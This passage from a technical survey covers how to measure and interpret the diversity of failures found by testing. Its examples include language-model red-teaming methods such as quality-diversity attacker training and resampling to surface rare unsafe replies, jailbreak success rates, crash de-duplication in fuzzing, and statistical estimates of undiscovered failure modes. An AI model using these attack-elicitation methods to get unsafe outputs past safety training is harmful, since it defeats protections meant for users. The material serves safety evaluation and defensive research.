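A novelty bonus leaves the attacker to find its own way of being different, which may be trivial. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang and colleagues instead tell the attacker which kind of harm c and which style s to aim for, and reward it for hitting that target. The reward for an attack x is the average, over the target model's replies, of

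P(harm c) × P(style s) × P(reply is unsafe),

where judge models supply the three probabilities. Suppose the attacker's target is a technical style, but it falls back on a role play that works well. If the reply is unsafe with probability 0.9 and shows the right kind of harm with probability 0.8, but the attack has the right style with probability only 0.1, the reward is 0.07. A technical attack that worked equally well, with a style probability of 0.9, would earn 0.65.

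The method trains four attackers at once and divides the styles among them. Every 400 steps, it reassigns the styles based on which ones each attacker produces most often. An archive that can hold several attacks per cell supplies examples for further training. In tests with parts of the method removed, the archive and the targeted reward each improved coverage.

The full method filled 96–98% of the grid, compared with 74–80% for the GFlowNet. The wider coverage did not clearly weaken the attacks. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average best score per filled cell, which was about 0.7 for all three methods against Llama-3.1-8B. The full method's average was lower than ordinary reinforcement learning's against Gemma-2-9B (0.62 versus 0.72) and higher against Qwen2.5-7B (0.86 versus 0.78). These averages include only the best attack in each cell, so they don't show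 how often the attackers succeed overall.

Training took 48 hours instead of 112 because the attackers can train in parallel. The number of tests was the same, so this saves waiting time but not necessarily computation.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because only that method trained on the grid used for scoring. The attackers might also have learned to suit the particular model that labelled their styles, so Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel them. The new method's QD-score against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 102 to 96, still far above the GFlowNet's 72. A grid built on entirely different categories would be a harder test.

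### Sampling varied replies

A tester can also look for failures without training an attacker or changing the request. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model that almost always refuses a harmful request may occasionally comply. If an unsafe reply has probability ρ, the chance of seeing at least one in N independent replies is

1 − (1 − ρ)^N.

With ρ = 0.5%, this probability is about 8% for 16 replies and 99% for 1,024. But nearly all of the 1,024 replies will be refusals, which take time to generate and give the tester no new information.

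Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, save most of this work by dropping similar replies before they are complete. To obtain 64 replies, their method:

1. starts 1,024 replies and stops each after 64 tokens;
2. keeps a varied set of 256 and extends each by another 64 tokens;
3. keeps a varied set of 64 and completes them.

At each selection, the method looks for the set that maximises

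average quality + λ × average distance between pairs.

The method measures quality by the typical probability that the model gives to each token, which helps filter out gibberish, and it computes distances from embeddings. Finding the best set would take too long, so the method adds one reply at a time, choosing whichever improves the total most. The resulting total is always at least half of the best possible value.

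Across four models and four collections of harmful requests, the 64 selected replies included an unsafe one for 96% of requests on average, compared with 70% for 64 ordinary replies. For every pairing of model and collection, the method reached at least 97% of the success rate of 1,024 complete replies, in 8–29% of the time. It is slower than drawing 64 ordinary replies, which should take about 6% of the time needed for 1,024. It also needs access to the model's internal states, although another model could supply the embeddings.

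This method cannot find a weakness that the chosen request doesn't trigger. For Qwen3-32B, a larger model, 1,024 ordinary replies to each request included an unsafe one for only 56% of requests. Adding a short phrase that encourages compliance raised the success rate of the 64 selected replies from 43% to 100%, so varying the request can matter as much as varying the replies. Many different unsafe replies to one request may also have a single cause, because a model that has started to comply can give the same kind of help in many ways.

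Varied unsafe replies may still be useful for making a model safer. Hajra and colleagues trained copies of a model to avoid the unsafe replies that different sampling methods had found, then tested each copy on 64 replies per request, sampled in the ordinary way. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 36% after training on failures from ordinary sampling, and to 24% after training on failures from their new method. They credit the greater variety of the failures, but their method also usually finds more unsafe replies, so some of the improvement may come from training on more examples.

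## Do diversity scores track distinct causes?

A diversity score helps developers only if sets of failures with higher scores tend to have more distinct causes. To test this, researchers need failures with known causes. Old software is a good source, because its developers have repaired many of the bugs and kept a record of every change.

### "Unique" crashes and real bugs

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reports an experiment on cxxfilt, a program that turns the garbled function names in compiled C++ code back into readable ones. The researchers ran the fuzzer AFL and a variant called AFLFast in repeated 24-hour trials and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique under AFL's rule. They then built 812 later versions of the program and ran every input on every version. Nine repairs stopped all but about 100 of the crashes, so AFL's rule overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more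 than 6,000.

Stack hashes, which label a crash by the last few functions on its call stack, did better but still gave 595 labels for the nine bugs.

Overcounting can change which fuzzer looks better because it inflates the counts for some bugs more than others. Two of the bugs caused about 12,000 crashes each, but one had 159 labels and the other had 15. A fuzzer that found only the first bug would look about ten times as productive as one that found only the second.

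Counting "unique" crashes also distorted the comparison between the two fuzzers in practice. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, a difference that chance could hardly explain (p = 10⁻¹⁰). But it found only slightly more bugs per trial, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

Stack hashes also gave different bugs the same label. About 16% of the labels included crashes from more than one bug. One rare bug caused only two crashes, and both had labels shared with other bugs, so a developer who kept one crash per label could have thrown both away. The three bugs that every trial found accounted for 98% of the crashes. These results come from one small program, and the researchers leave open whether other programs behave the same way.

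### Better grouping still splits and merges

In *Igor*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the overcounting to the fact that fuzzers are designed to reach new code, so their crashing inputs run through a lot of code unrelated to the bug. Their grouping tool, Igor, alters each crashing input so that the program runs as little code as possible while still crashing in the same place. It then draws a graph of which piece of code followed which, and groups crashes with similar graphs.

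The researchers tried this on 5,531 crashes, sampled from about 254,000, in ten programs with 39 known bugs. Igor sorted the crashes into 48 groups. Grouping by the full call stack would give more than 1,000 groups, although about 900 of those come from one program, the XML reader xmllint.

Igor sorted the failures from 39 bugs into 48 groups, with errors in both directions. It put the eight bugs in xmllint into 14 groups, and the three bugs in pdftoppm, which converts PDF pages to images, into two. It got the number of groups right for six of the ten programs. Because splits and merges partly cancel out in the total, a tester should check which failures were grouped together as well as the number of groups.

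### The repair test

Both studies used the patch test described earlier to group crashes by cause. It is called the *repair test* here because it works with any kind of repair. Under this test, two failures share a cause if one repair removes both. The tester applies one repair at a time, reruns every failure, and assigns those that disappear to that repair.

The repair has to be narrow, as the earlier example of rejecting all long inputs showed. One change to cxxfilt had imported a batch of fixes, so the researchers split it into five.

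A crash can also disappear by chance. A program that reads past the end of a block of memory crashes only if it hits a forbidden address, and an unrelated change can move the data so that the read no longer hits one. The researchers therefore built each version with extra checks that report such a read even when it doesn't crash the program. They could not explain why four inputs still stopped crashing, and did not assign those inputs to any bug.

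Official lists of bugs are imperfect too. Jiang and colleagues had to drop six catalogued vulnerabilities because they were duplicates, equivalents or partial fixes of others.

Holmes and Groce's version of the test uses many small changes to a compiler and counts only those that break no previously passing test. They measured the Jaccard distance between the sets of changes that stop each failure. If 100 changes stop each of two failures and 90 of these are the same, 20 of the 110 distinct changes stop only one failure, so the distance is 0.18. If five changes stop each failure and none are the same, the distance is 1. On two real compilers, this distance separated failures with different causes better than the best earlier methods, which compared things like the text of the tests or the code they ran.

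### Clusters of mistakes in image classifiers

Trained models have no list of past repairs. Aghababaeyan (2024) notes in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability* that even defining a fault in a neural network is hard, because failures often come from complex interactions between the input and what the network has learned.

An earlier study by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used clusters of mistakes as a substitute. The researchers took networks that classify images and:

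1. collected the images that each network got wrong;
2. described each image by 512 features taken from VGG-16, a separate network trained on a huge collection of photographs, and added the correct label and the wrong answer;
3. grouped the descriptions with HDBSCAN, a program that looks for dense clusters and sets isolated items aside as noise.

They counted each cluster as one fault. For one network that reads handwritten digits, about 9,300 mistakes formed 85 clusters. For a network that recognises objects such as cats and trucks, about 3,600 mistakes formed 177 clusters.

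The researchers then checked which measures predict how many faults a set of test images reveals. One was *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's neurons that at least one image activates. It is modelled on code coverage, but a few images are usually enough to make it high. The others measured diversity, and the best predictor among them was *geometric diversity*, the volume spanned by the images' feature vectors. This volume is large when the vectors point in very different directions and zero if two of them are identical.

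Image sets with higher geometric diversity revealed more faults, meaning that the network's mistakes on them belonged to more clusters. Neuron coverage and its more elaborate variants did not correlate with faults. In a pilot experiment, neither diversity nor coverage predicted the share of images that the network got wrong.

The choice of diversity measure also matters, because the standard deviation, another candidate, can score two tight groups higher than an evenly spread set. Six tests at 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10 have a standard deviation of 5, while six at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have a standard deviation of about 3.4.

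#### Are the clusters really faults?

The result favours geometric diversity partly because both that measure and the clusters use features from VGG-16. A set that is spread out in those features will tend to cover more clusters whether or not the clusters have different causes. Neuron coverage is measured on the network under test, so it doesn't have this advantage. The comparison is therefore convincing only if independent evidence links the clusters to causes.

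Aghababaeyan and colleagues looked for such evidence with a version of the repair test. For each of the ten largest clusters, they retrained the network on its original data plus a random 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the other 15%. They reasoned that if the mistakes in a cluster share a cause, training on most of them should correct the rest.

But this test cannot detect when a cluster combines two causes, because a random 85% of the cluster will include examples of both, and retraining can fix both at once. A stricter test would divide the cluster by some visible difference, such as dark and light images, train on one side only, and check whether the mistakes on the other side disappear. To detect one cause split across two clusters, the tester would train on one cluster and check whether the mistakes in the other disappear.

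The researchers did not test the smallest clusters, where a rare fault would be. They also discarded the isolated mistakes, which may be the most interesting ones for a safety tester. These made up almost 9% of one network's mistakes on test images.

### OpenRT's diversity scores

For language models, researchers usually report a diversity score without checking it against causes. *OpenRT*, the red-teaming toolkit from January 2026, is a good example because it scores many attack methods against one model, GPT-5.2. The success rates in the table are also for GPT-5.2.

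| Attack method | Diversity score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| PAIR | 0.787 | 38.5% |
| HADES | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| Mousetrap | 0.174 | 97.5% |
| CipherChat | 0.055 | 14.5% |
| JOOD | below 0.001 | 65.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | below 0.001 | 0.5% |

Success rate and diversity score are only loosely related. Mousetrap succeeds almost as often as EvoSynth but has about a fifth of its diversity score. Across the 16 methods whose scores appear in the paper's text, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.4.

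Rainbow Teaming's low score is surprising because the method was designed to produce variety. OpenRT interprets the score as a sign that the method writes nearly identical prompts for different requests. A simpler explanation is that it almost never succeeded against GPT-5.2. The success rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a list of 200 requests, so Rainbow Teaming probably succeeded only once. The paper defines the score as the average distance between pairs of successful prompts, so a score of zero would mean only that there was no pair to compare. The score would have been more informative for Gemini 3 Pro, against which 73.5% of Rainbow Teaming's attacks succeeded, but the paper gives scores only for GPT-5.2.

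HADES has a diversity score of 0.604 although none of its attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded, so the published scores can't all follow the published definition.

A method built for diversity can get a low diversity score even when many of its attacks succeed. If Rainbow Teaming reuses one effective wording in many cells, its grid is full but the embeddings stay close together. JOOD attacks through altered images, so its images may vary while the accompanying text barely changes.

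A high score is just as hard to interpret, because the score compares successful attacks on different requests. Suppose an attacker puts the same fictional frame around requests about fraud, weapons and harassment. The embeddings will differ because the tester supplied requests on different topics, even though the attack is the same. A method that writes requests in cipher hides those differences, which may partly explain CipherChat's low score. Testers can avoid the problem by comparing only attacks on the same request, as Tava did, or by reporting the diversity of the original requests as a baseline.

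### More clusters or more failures?

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting causes. Its tool looks for questions with checkable answers that a language model gets wrong. One kind of search moves to new topics, and another makes small changes to a question it has already tried. A language model then describes the error in each wrong answer, and the tool clusters the failures using both the question and the error description. This should help separate failures that share a topic but have different mechanisms.

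Across 12 models, the number of clusters rose with the average error rate (r = 0.864). Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of clusters is a meaningful signal of diversity "rather than an artifact of the discovery process".

The correlation doesn't show that, because each model answered 500 questions and a model with a higher error rate therefore supplied more failures to cluster. Llama-3.1-8B got 400 wrong and had 19 clusters, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got 209 wrong and had 10. That is one cluster for every 21 failures in both cases. (For two other models in the same comparison, it was one for every 18 and one for every 27.)

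More failures can produce more clusters even when the models have the same weaknesses, because HDBSCAN treats groups below a minimum size as noise. Suppose the minimum is six and a certain failure mode turns up three times on average in a search. It will turn up at least six times, enough to form a cluster, in about 8% of searches. If the model fails that way twice as often, the average rises to six and the mode forms a cluster in about 55% of searches.

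ProbeLLM's other experiments suggest that the number of failures affects the number of clusters but doesn't fully determine it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% wrong and had six clusters. When Llama 3.3 wrote them, it got 56% wrong and had 11. Gemini had the same weaknesses both times, though the second set of questions may have exposed more of them. But the number of failures can't explain why GPT-4o-mini had fewer clusters than Ministral 3 8B (10 against 16), because its error rate was higher (63% against 57%).

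To test whether weaker models have more failure modes, the researchers could cluster an equal number of randomly chosen failures from each model, say 120. If weaker models still had more clusters, the case for more failure modes would be much stronger.

One comparison in the paper comes close to this. For Llama-3.1-8B, existing benchmarks produced four clusters and ProbeLLM produced 19. Each set had about 240 clustered failures in total. But the search that makes small changes to earlier questions produces tight bunches of similar failures, which HDBSCAN is designed to detect. Some of the 19 clusters may therefore each be one question and its variants.

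#### What the human checks add

Human reviewers found the clusters coherent and well separated, and rated the descriptions of the failure modes as faithful and useful. This is evidence that people can make sense of the clusters, which is valuable in itself, but the reviewers could not know what caused the failures.

They also judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. If the remaining 6% are spread evenly, they could account for up to a fifth of the "failures" of a model with a 29% error rate, such as GPT-5.2 in one experiment. A cluster of these false failures would be caused by a fault in the test rather than in the model.

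Depending on the model, between 32% and 51% of the failures did not fall into any cluster. The clusters were fairly stable. When the researchers varied the settings, pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting shared one under 55–82% of the settings on average.

Huang and colleagues also trained two models on the failures and got better answers to similar questions without losing general performance. They trained on all kinds of failure together, so the result shows that the failures were useful but not that each cluster has its own cause. Training on one cluster at a time would have made the experiment a repair test.

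### Raising the score without a new cause

Suppose a tester has ten copies of one successful attack, which works because the model complies with anything presented as fiction. The copies have a Vendi score of 1 and a Self-BLEU of 1, the value for complete repetition. The tester then translates nine of them into nine other languages. The texts share almost no words, so Self-BLEU falls to nearly 0. If the embeddings of any two versions have a similarity of 0.6, the mean pairwise distance rises to 0.4 and the Vendi score to 4.2. A grid with a language axis would go from one filled cell to ten, even though all ten versions still work for the same reason.

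Rewording has a similar effect on measures of word overlap. Rewording or translation would raise the score less if an embedding captured meaning perfectly, but the tester could still raise it by changing the story's characters, setting and topic. A search rewarded for diversity may make such changes on its own, because they are easier to find than a second weakness. If a search was optimized for a diversity score, a high score is therefore weak evidence that it found more causes.

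A translation sometimes exposes a new cause. If a model learned to refuse mainly from English examples, an attack may work in Finnish because of that gap rather than the fictional frame. To check, the tester could send the same request in Finnish without the frame. They could also train a copy of the model to refuse the English version and see whether the Finnish version still works.

Scores can also miss causes that are there, as a measure of distance between inputs would with the two crashes of the travel-time program.

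### Checks a tester can run

A tester can check how far to trust a diversity score by planting defects. Some fuzzing benchmarks contain inserted bugs that print a message when an input triggers them, so the tester immediately knows the cause of each crash. With a language model, the tester could train several copies with one deliberate weakness each, and another copy with all of them. They would search the last copy for failures, then rerun each failing input on the single-weakness copies to see which weakness reproduces the failure. They could then put together sets of 50 failures with one, two or five causes and check whether the score ranks sets with more causes higher. Meyer's objection to artificial errors applies here too, since planted weaknesses may be tidier than natural ones.

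For the system's own failures, the repair test is the best evidence. The tester can repair only a few groups that the score rates as very different, one at a time and with a control copy, as suggested earlier for the cells of a grid. If repairing one group also removes the failures in another, the score is probably counting one cause as two. It also helps to train on only part of a group, such as the English examples, because failures that remain in the rest of the group may have a separate cause.

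Having people sort a sample takes less work than repair tests. Two reviewers who don't know the scores could judge, for each of 100 pairs of failures, whether one repair would probably fix both. If they agree with the automatic grouping on 90 pairs, the true rate of agreement is probably between 83% and 94%. The sample should include both pairs scored as close and pairs scored as far apart, or it will reveal only one kind of error. Pairs on which the reviewers disagree with each other are good candidates for a repair test.

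When comparing two search methods, the tester should cut both sets of failures to the same size by random sampling, repeat the sampling several times, and calculate more than one measure. A Vendi score and a mean pairwise distance from the same embedding will often agree because both miss the differences that the embedding misses. Combining one of them with a measure based on something else, such as what the system did during the failure, is more informative. If the two measures rank the methods differently, the tester will usually learn more from reading 20 failures from each set than from calculating a third score.

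## How can testers estimate the kinds of failure not yet found?

A diversity score describes the failures a search has already found. To decide whether to keep testing, developers also need to estimate how many kinds are still missing. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a forest survey missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to software testing, treating each failure mode as a species and each failure as an animal caught in the survey.

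Böhme's central hypothesis is that almost all the information about undiscovered species (here, failure modes) comes from the rare ones already found. If testers have seen a mode only once, they could easily have missed it, so there are probably others like it that they did miss. A mode seen 300 times is little evidence of what remains undiscovered, because testers were never likely to miss it.

### The chance that the next failure is new

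Suppose a tester draws 1,000 failures at random and sorts them into 40 modes. Twelve modes appear once, six appear twice, and the rest appear more often. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is

modes seen once / failures sampled = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%.

To see why this works, imagine drawing one more failure, which makes 1,001. The last one is new only if its mode appears exactly once among all 1,001. Any of the failures was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of failures that are the only one of their mode. The tester has 1,000 failures instead of 1,001, but that hardly changes the share. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting, gives the exact version:

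expected number of modes seen once in n + 1 draws / (n + 1) = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, summed over the modes,

where p is the probability of a mode. Each term on the right is the chance that the first n draws miss a mode and the next one hits it.

Alan Turing developed the estimate while breaking Enigma codes, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good forgot the details.

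The estimate is rough because only 12 modes were seen once. The usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.2%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution of probabilities, but for 1,000 failures it allows an error of 16 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The 1.2% also applies per failure, not per test, so if 4% of tests fail, only about one test in 2,000 will reveal a new failure mode.

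### How many modes are missing?

The *Chao1* estimate of the total number of modes is

modes found + (modes seen once)² / (2 × modes seen twice) = 40 + 144/12 = 52.

Suppose the system has about 33 rare modes, each of which turns up once per 1,000 failures on average. By chance, a sample of 1,000 failures will miss about 12 of them, include another 12 once, and include six twice. The tester can't see how many modes were missed, but the formula recovers that number from the 12 seen once and the six seen twice. If some rare modes are much rarer than others, more than 12 are missing, so 52 is best read as a lower bound. That bound is also uncertain, with a standard 95% interval from about 43 to 85.

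Böhme also gives a formula for the number of new modes to expect in m more failures:

M × [1 − (1 − f / (nM + f))^m],

where M is the estimated number of missing modes, f is the number seen once and n is the number of failures so far. In the example, another 1,000 failures should reveal seven or eight new modes. Ecologists usually advise against predicting further ahead than this, which doubles the original sample.

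### Errors in grouping

Both estimates depend on modes seen once or twice, where mistakes in grouping cause the largest errors. The table shows how the results in the example change if the tester sorts the same 1,000 failures differently.

| Grouping | Modes | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance next is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 12 | 6 | 1.2% | 52 |
| Ten odd variants of a common mode get their own labels | 50 | 22 | 6 | 2.2% | 90 |
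| Three pairs of matching failures are split | 43 | 18 | 3 | 1.8% | 97 |
| Six modes seen once are merged into common ones | 34 | 6 | 6 | 0.6% | 37 |

Splitting three pairs nearly doubles the estimated total. Merging six rare modes into common ones lowers it to below the 40 modes in the sample.

Some grouping tools make the calculation meaningless. HDBSCAN, which Huang and colleagues used for ProbeLLM, never forms a group of one, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero no matter how many modes are missing. If the tester counts every item that HDBSCAN labels as noise as a separate mode, both estimates rise sharply.

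A tester can at least check the rare modes by hand. In the example, the tester would read 24 failures and decide whether each really differs from the common modes. Rare modes that have been grouped with common ones are harder to find.

### Trials on real programs

Böhme tested the estimates by running the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. Crashes were too rare to count, so each different path that inputs took through the program counted as a species.

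| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL's display would have misled a tester here. After 12 hours, it showed 18 minutes since the last new path. After 24 hours, it showed only 31 seconds, although new paths had become much rarer.

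The estimated total was less steady. It was about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and 5,200 at 24 hours. The first estimate was too high and the second too low, as AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week.

Böhme also ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. For two of the programs, the number of paths never levelled off. For the XML library libxml2, it rose from about 7,700 after 100 hours to 10,800 after 800. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the estimated share of paths found fell from 93% after 48 hours to 89% after 100, because the estimated total grew faster than the number of paths found.

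AFL never crashed libjpeg-turbo. A crash would have counted as a new species (here, a new path), so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a first crash. The limit may be far above the true chance, because most new paths are harmless. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) therefore distinguishes the chance of finding anything new from the chance of finding a new bug.

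The closest experiment with language models concerns knowledge rather than failures. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems. They discarded invalid answers, merged different names for the same theorem, and estimated how many theorems each model would name in a hundred times as many answers. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 against 702) but had a lower estimated total (1,064 against 1,189).

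Those totals deserve little trust. Böhme cites a proof that predictions are reliable only up to about log(n) times the original sample, which is 13 times here, not 100. Some of the results are also impossible. Li and colleagues estimated that Mistral 7B could name 1,723 diseases of specific parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases of any kind. Their theorem estimates for two other models have the same problem.

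### Searches that learn

The statistics assume that every failure is an independent draw from the same distribution. This is true of random testing and of a fuzzer that ignores the results of its earlier tests. Most of the searches in the previous sections adapt to what they find, so the estimates can be too high or too low.

A search that keeps returning to the kinds of failure it has already found makes the system look fully explored. The hill-climbing search found 500 low-sun failures and nothing else, so no failure mode appears exactly once. The estimated chance of finding a new mode is therefore zero, and the estimated total number of modes is one. An attacker that has narrowed to a single style of attack would give a similar result.

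A search that avoids repeats has the opposite effect. If an attacker earns a bonus for novelty, or an archive discards anything similar to what it already holds, many modes will appear only once because the search suppressed repeats. Böhme describes an extreme case, a kind of fuzzer that works out a new path for every test. Each path is then seen once, so the estimated chance of another new path stays at 100% until the paths run out. Böhme excludes such fuzzers from the method.

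Adaptive searches can also make sudden breakthroughs. The libjpeg-turbo campaign seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths before the six-hour mark, but then the number rose sharply. This can happen when a fuzzer happens to find a value that the program requires before it will process a file further. AFL changes its sampling only when it finds something new, so Böhme expects the bias to fade as discoveries slow down, though a slowdown may also come just before a breakthrough.

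Researchers have been working on corrections since then:

- *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which ecologists use for adaptive surveys. It gives more weight to finds that the survey was less likely to include. Testers rarely know those probabilities, but they can compare each prediction with what the search finds next and adjust for the error.
- Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, developed two new classes of estimators for searches whose chance of finding a given bug rises over time. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) summarises their finding that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk.
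- Lee, Tantithamthavorn and Böhme studied how to predict the rate at which a fuzzer will reach new code, so that a tester could stop once it falls below, say, ten new branches per 15 minutes. A regression model predicted adaptive campaigns more accurately than the existing methods.
- *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing estimators on artificial programs whose reachable code is known. It also suggests changing what counts as one sample, for example from a single input to a batch, to see whether the estimate holds.

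This work is about fuzzers, and mostly about code coverage. Red teamers can avoid much of the problem by freezing a trained attacker and drawing 1,000 fresh attacks from it. The attacker no longer learns, so the draws are independent and the statistics apply. But they describe only that attacker. If it has collapsed to a few kinds of attack, a low estimate means only that it has little left to find, and the model under test may still have many other weaknesses.

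### Failures that another search would find

Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* (2023) that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach. The same limit applies to the estimates. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. The ecologists will learn nothing about those species, however carefully they count rare ones elsewhere.

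*HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can rediscover 95 security flaws that AI had found in real software. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 in four passes. Ten models together found 84 in forty passes, so other models found at least 19 flaws that GPT-5.6 luna missed. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while GPT-5.6 luna's four passes cost $128.

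*FunFuzz* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the compiler GCC. Over 24 hours, the fuzzer Fuzz4All levelled off early, while FunFuzz kept finding new failures to the end, including many that Fuzz4All never found. A tester who had run only Fuzz4All might have concluded that GCC had few failures left.

Users and attackers can also try a different mix of conditions from the tester. Merging manoeuvres make up 0.1% of the driving assistant's test conditions, but someone who lives beside an awkward junction could have to merge on every trip, and attackers look for rare weaknesses. The 1.2% in the worked example therefore does not apply to that driver or to attackers.

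### Does discovery slow to a logarithm?

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose a general law for language models. Within one fixed use, such as reviewing contracts of a certain kind, they expect the number of error modes found after T failures to be at most

A + σ ln T,

up to some ceiling, where A and σ are constants for that use. They call this a postulate, since they do not derive it from anything more basic.

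If discovery follows this curve, the common modes appear early and each new one takes far more failures to find. Arbuzov and colleagues use σ = 1.85 as a cautious planning value. At that value, finding five more modes would require about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more about 220 times as many.

Arbuzov and colleagues cite as evidence that published lists of error categories are short. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts the failures of 83 models into 17 categories. Arbuzov and colleagues put the number of failures at 10,000 or more and set A to zero, which gives σ = 17 / ln(10,000) = 1.85. Two other lists, of coding and mathematical errors, have between 8 and 20 categories.

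A single point cannot establish the shape of a curve. The main alternative is a power law, in which the number of modes grows as T^b. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the lopsided failure counts described earlier would normally produce a power law. With b = 0.31, the power law and the logarithmic curve both give 17 modes at 10,000 failures. At a million failures, the logarithmic curve gives 26 modes and the power law gives 70.

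The categories are another problem. ErrorAtlas has a language model assign errors to categories and merge similar categories, so the number of categories depends partly on how readily the model merges them. It also pools many models and tasks, whereas the postulate is about a single use. In the coding list, two error types account for 86% of failures, but the larger, AssertionError, usually means only that the program ran and gave a wrong answer, which could have many different causes. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that named categories are an imperfect stand-in for the underlying failure modes.

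Research on ordinary software offers indirect support. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk found, in campaigns on almost 300 programs, that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, as a logarithmic curve would predict. *UltraFuzz* (2020) questions how general this result is, because coordinated machines achieved a speedup greater than the number of machines. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery rate as a power law that falls more slowly for more creative testers. The total number of bugs found grows logarithmically if the rate falls as 1/t, and faster if the rate falls more slowly.

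Arbuzov and colleagues describe a test that would show how the number of failure modes grows in a given use, and say that nobody has published such a test for any list of language model errors. The tester takes a large set of failures from one use, draws random subsets of different sizes, and plots the number of modes against subset size. If the curve is logarithmic, each doubling of the subset adds the same number of modes (about 1.3 if σ = 1.85). Under the power law above, each doubling multiplies the number of modes by about 1.24. If the curve is approaching a ceiling, the number of modes added by each doubling shrinks towards zero.

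The way testers group failures must not depend on the size of the subset. If a language model sorts failures into 15 or 20 categories however many it reads, any system's curve would look flat. Testers can avoid this by asking whether one repair would fix both failures in a pair, though this takes more work.

### What a flat curve can show

All three kinds of curve fit the worked example. A curve with a ceiling of 52 and a logarithmic curve both predict 12 modes seen once and six seen twice. A power law with b = 0.3 predicts 12 seen once and four seen twice, and the difference between four and six could easily be due to chance. The table shows how many modes each curve predicts as the sample grows.

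| Failures sampled | Ceiling | Logarithmic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 52 | 68 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 52 | 95 | 159 |

The tester can therefore tell developers that about one failure in 80 is currently of a new kind, and that another 1,000 failures from the same search should reveal about eight more modes. The tester can't say that only 12 modes remain. A flat curve doesn't rule out a serious failure either, because the estimates don't account for severity. The estimates also apply only to the version tested, since a repair, a new tool or a different group of users can introduce new modes.

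Random tests of the driving assistant could give a flat curve and still miss one of its two failure modes. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 tests find no merging failure. The estimated chance that the next test finds a new mode would then be zero, which is only 0.1 percentage points too low, but the estimated number of modes would be one instead of two.

When a curve flattens, a tester should try a search that works differently before stopping. If 200 random failures from the second search all belong to known modes, then new modes probably make up less than 1.5% of what that search would find. If several belong to new modes, the first curve flattened because the first search had reached its limits while there were still modes left to find.
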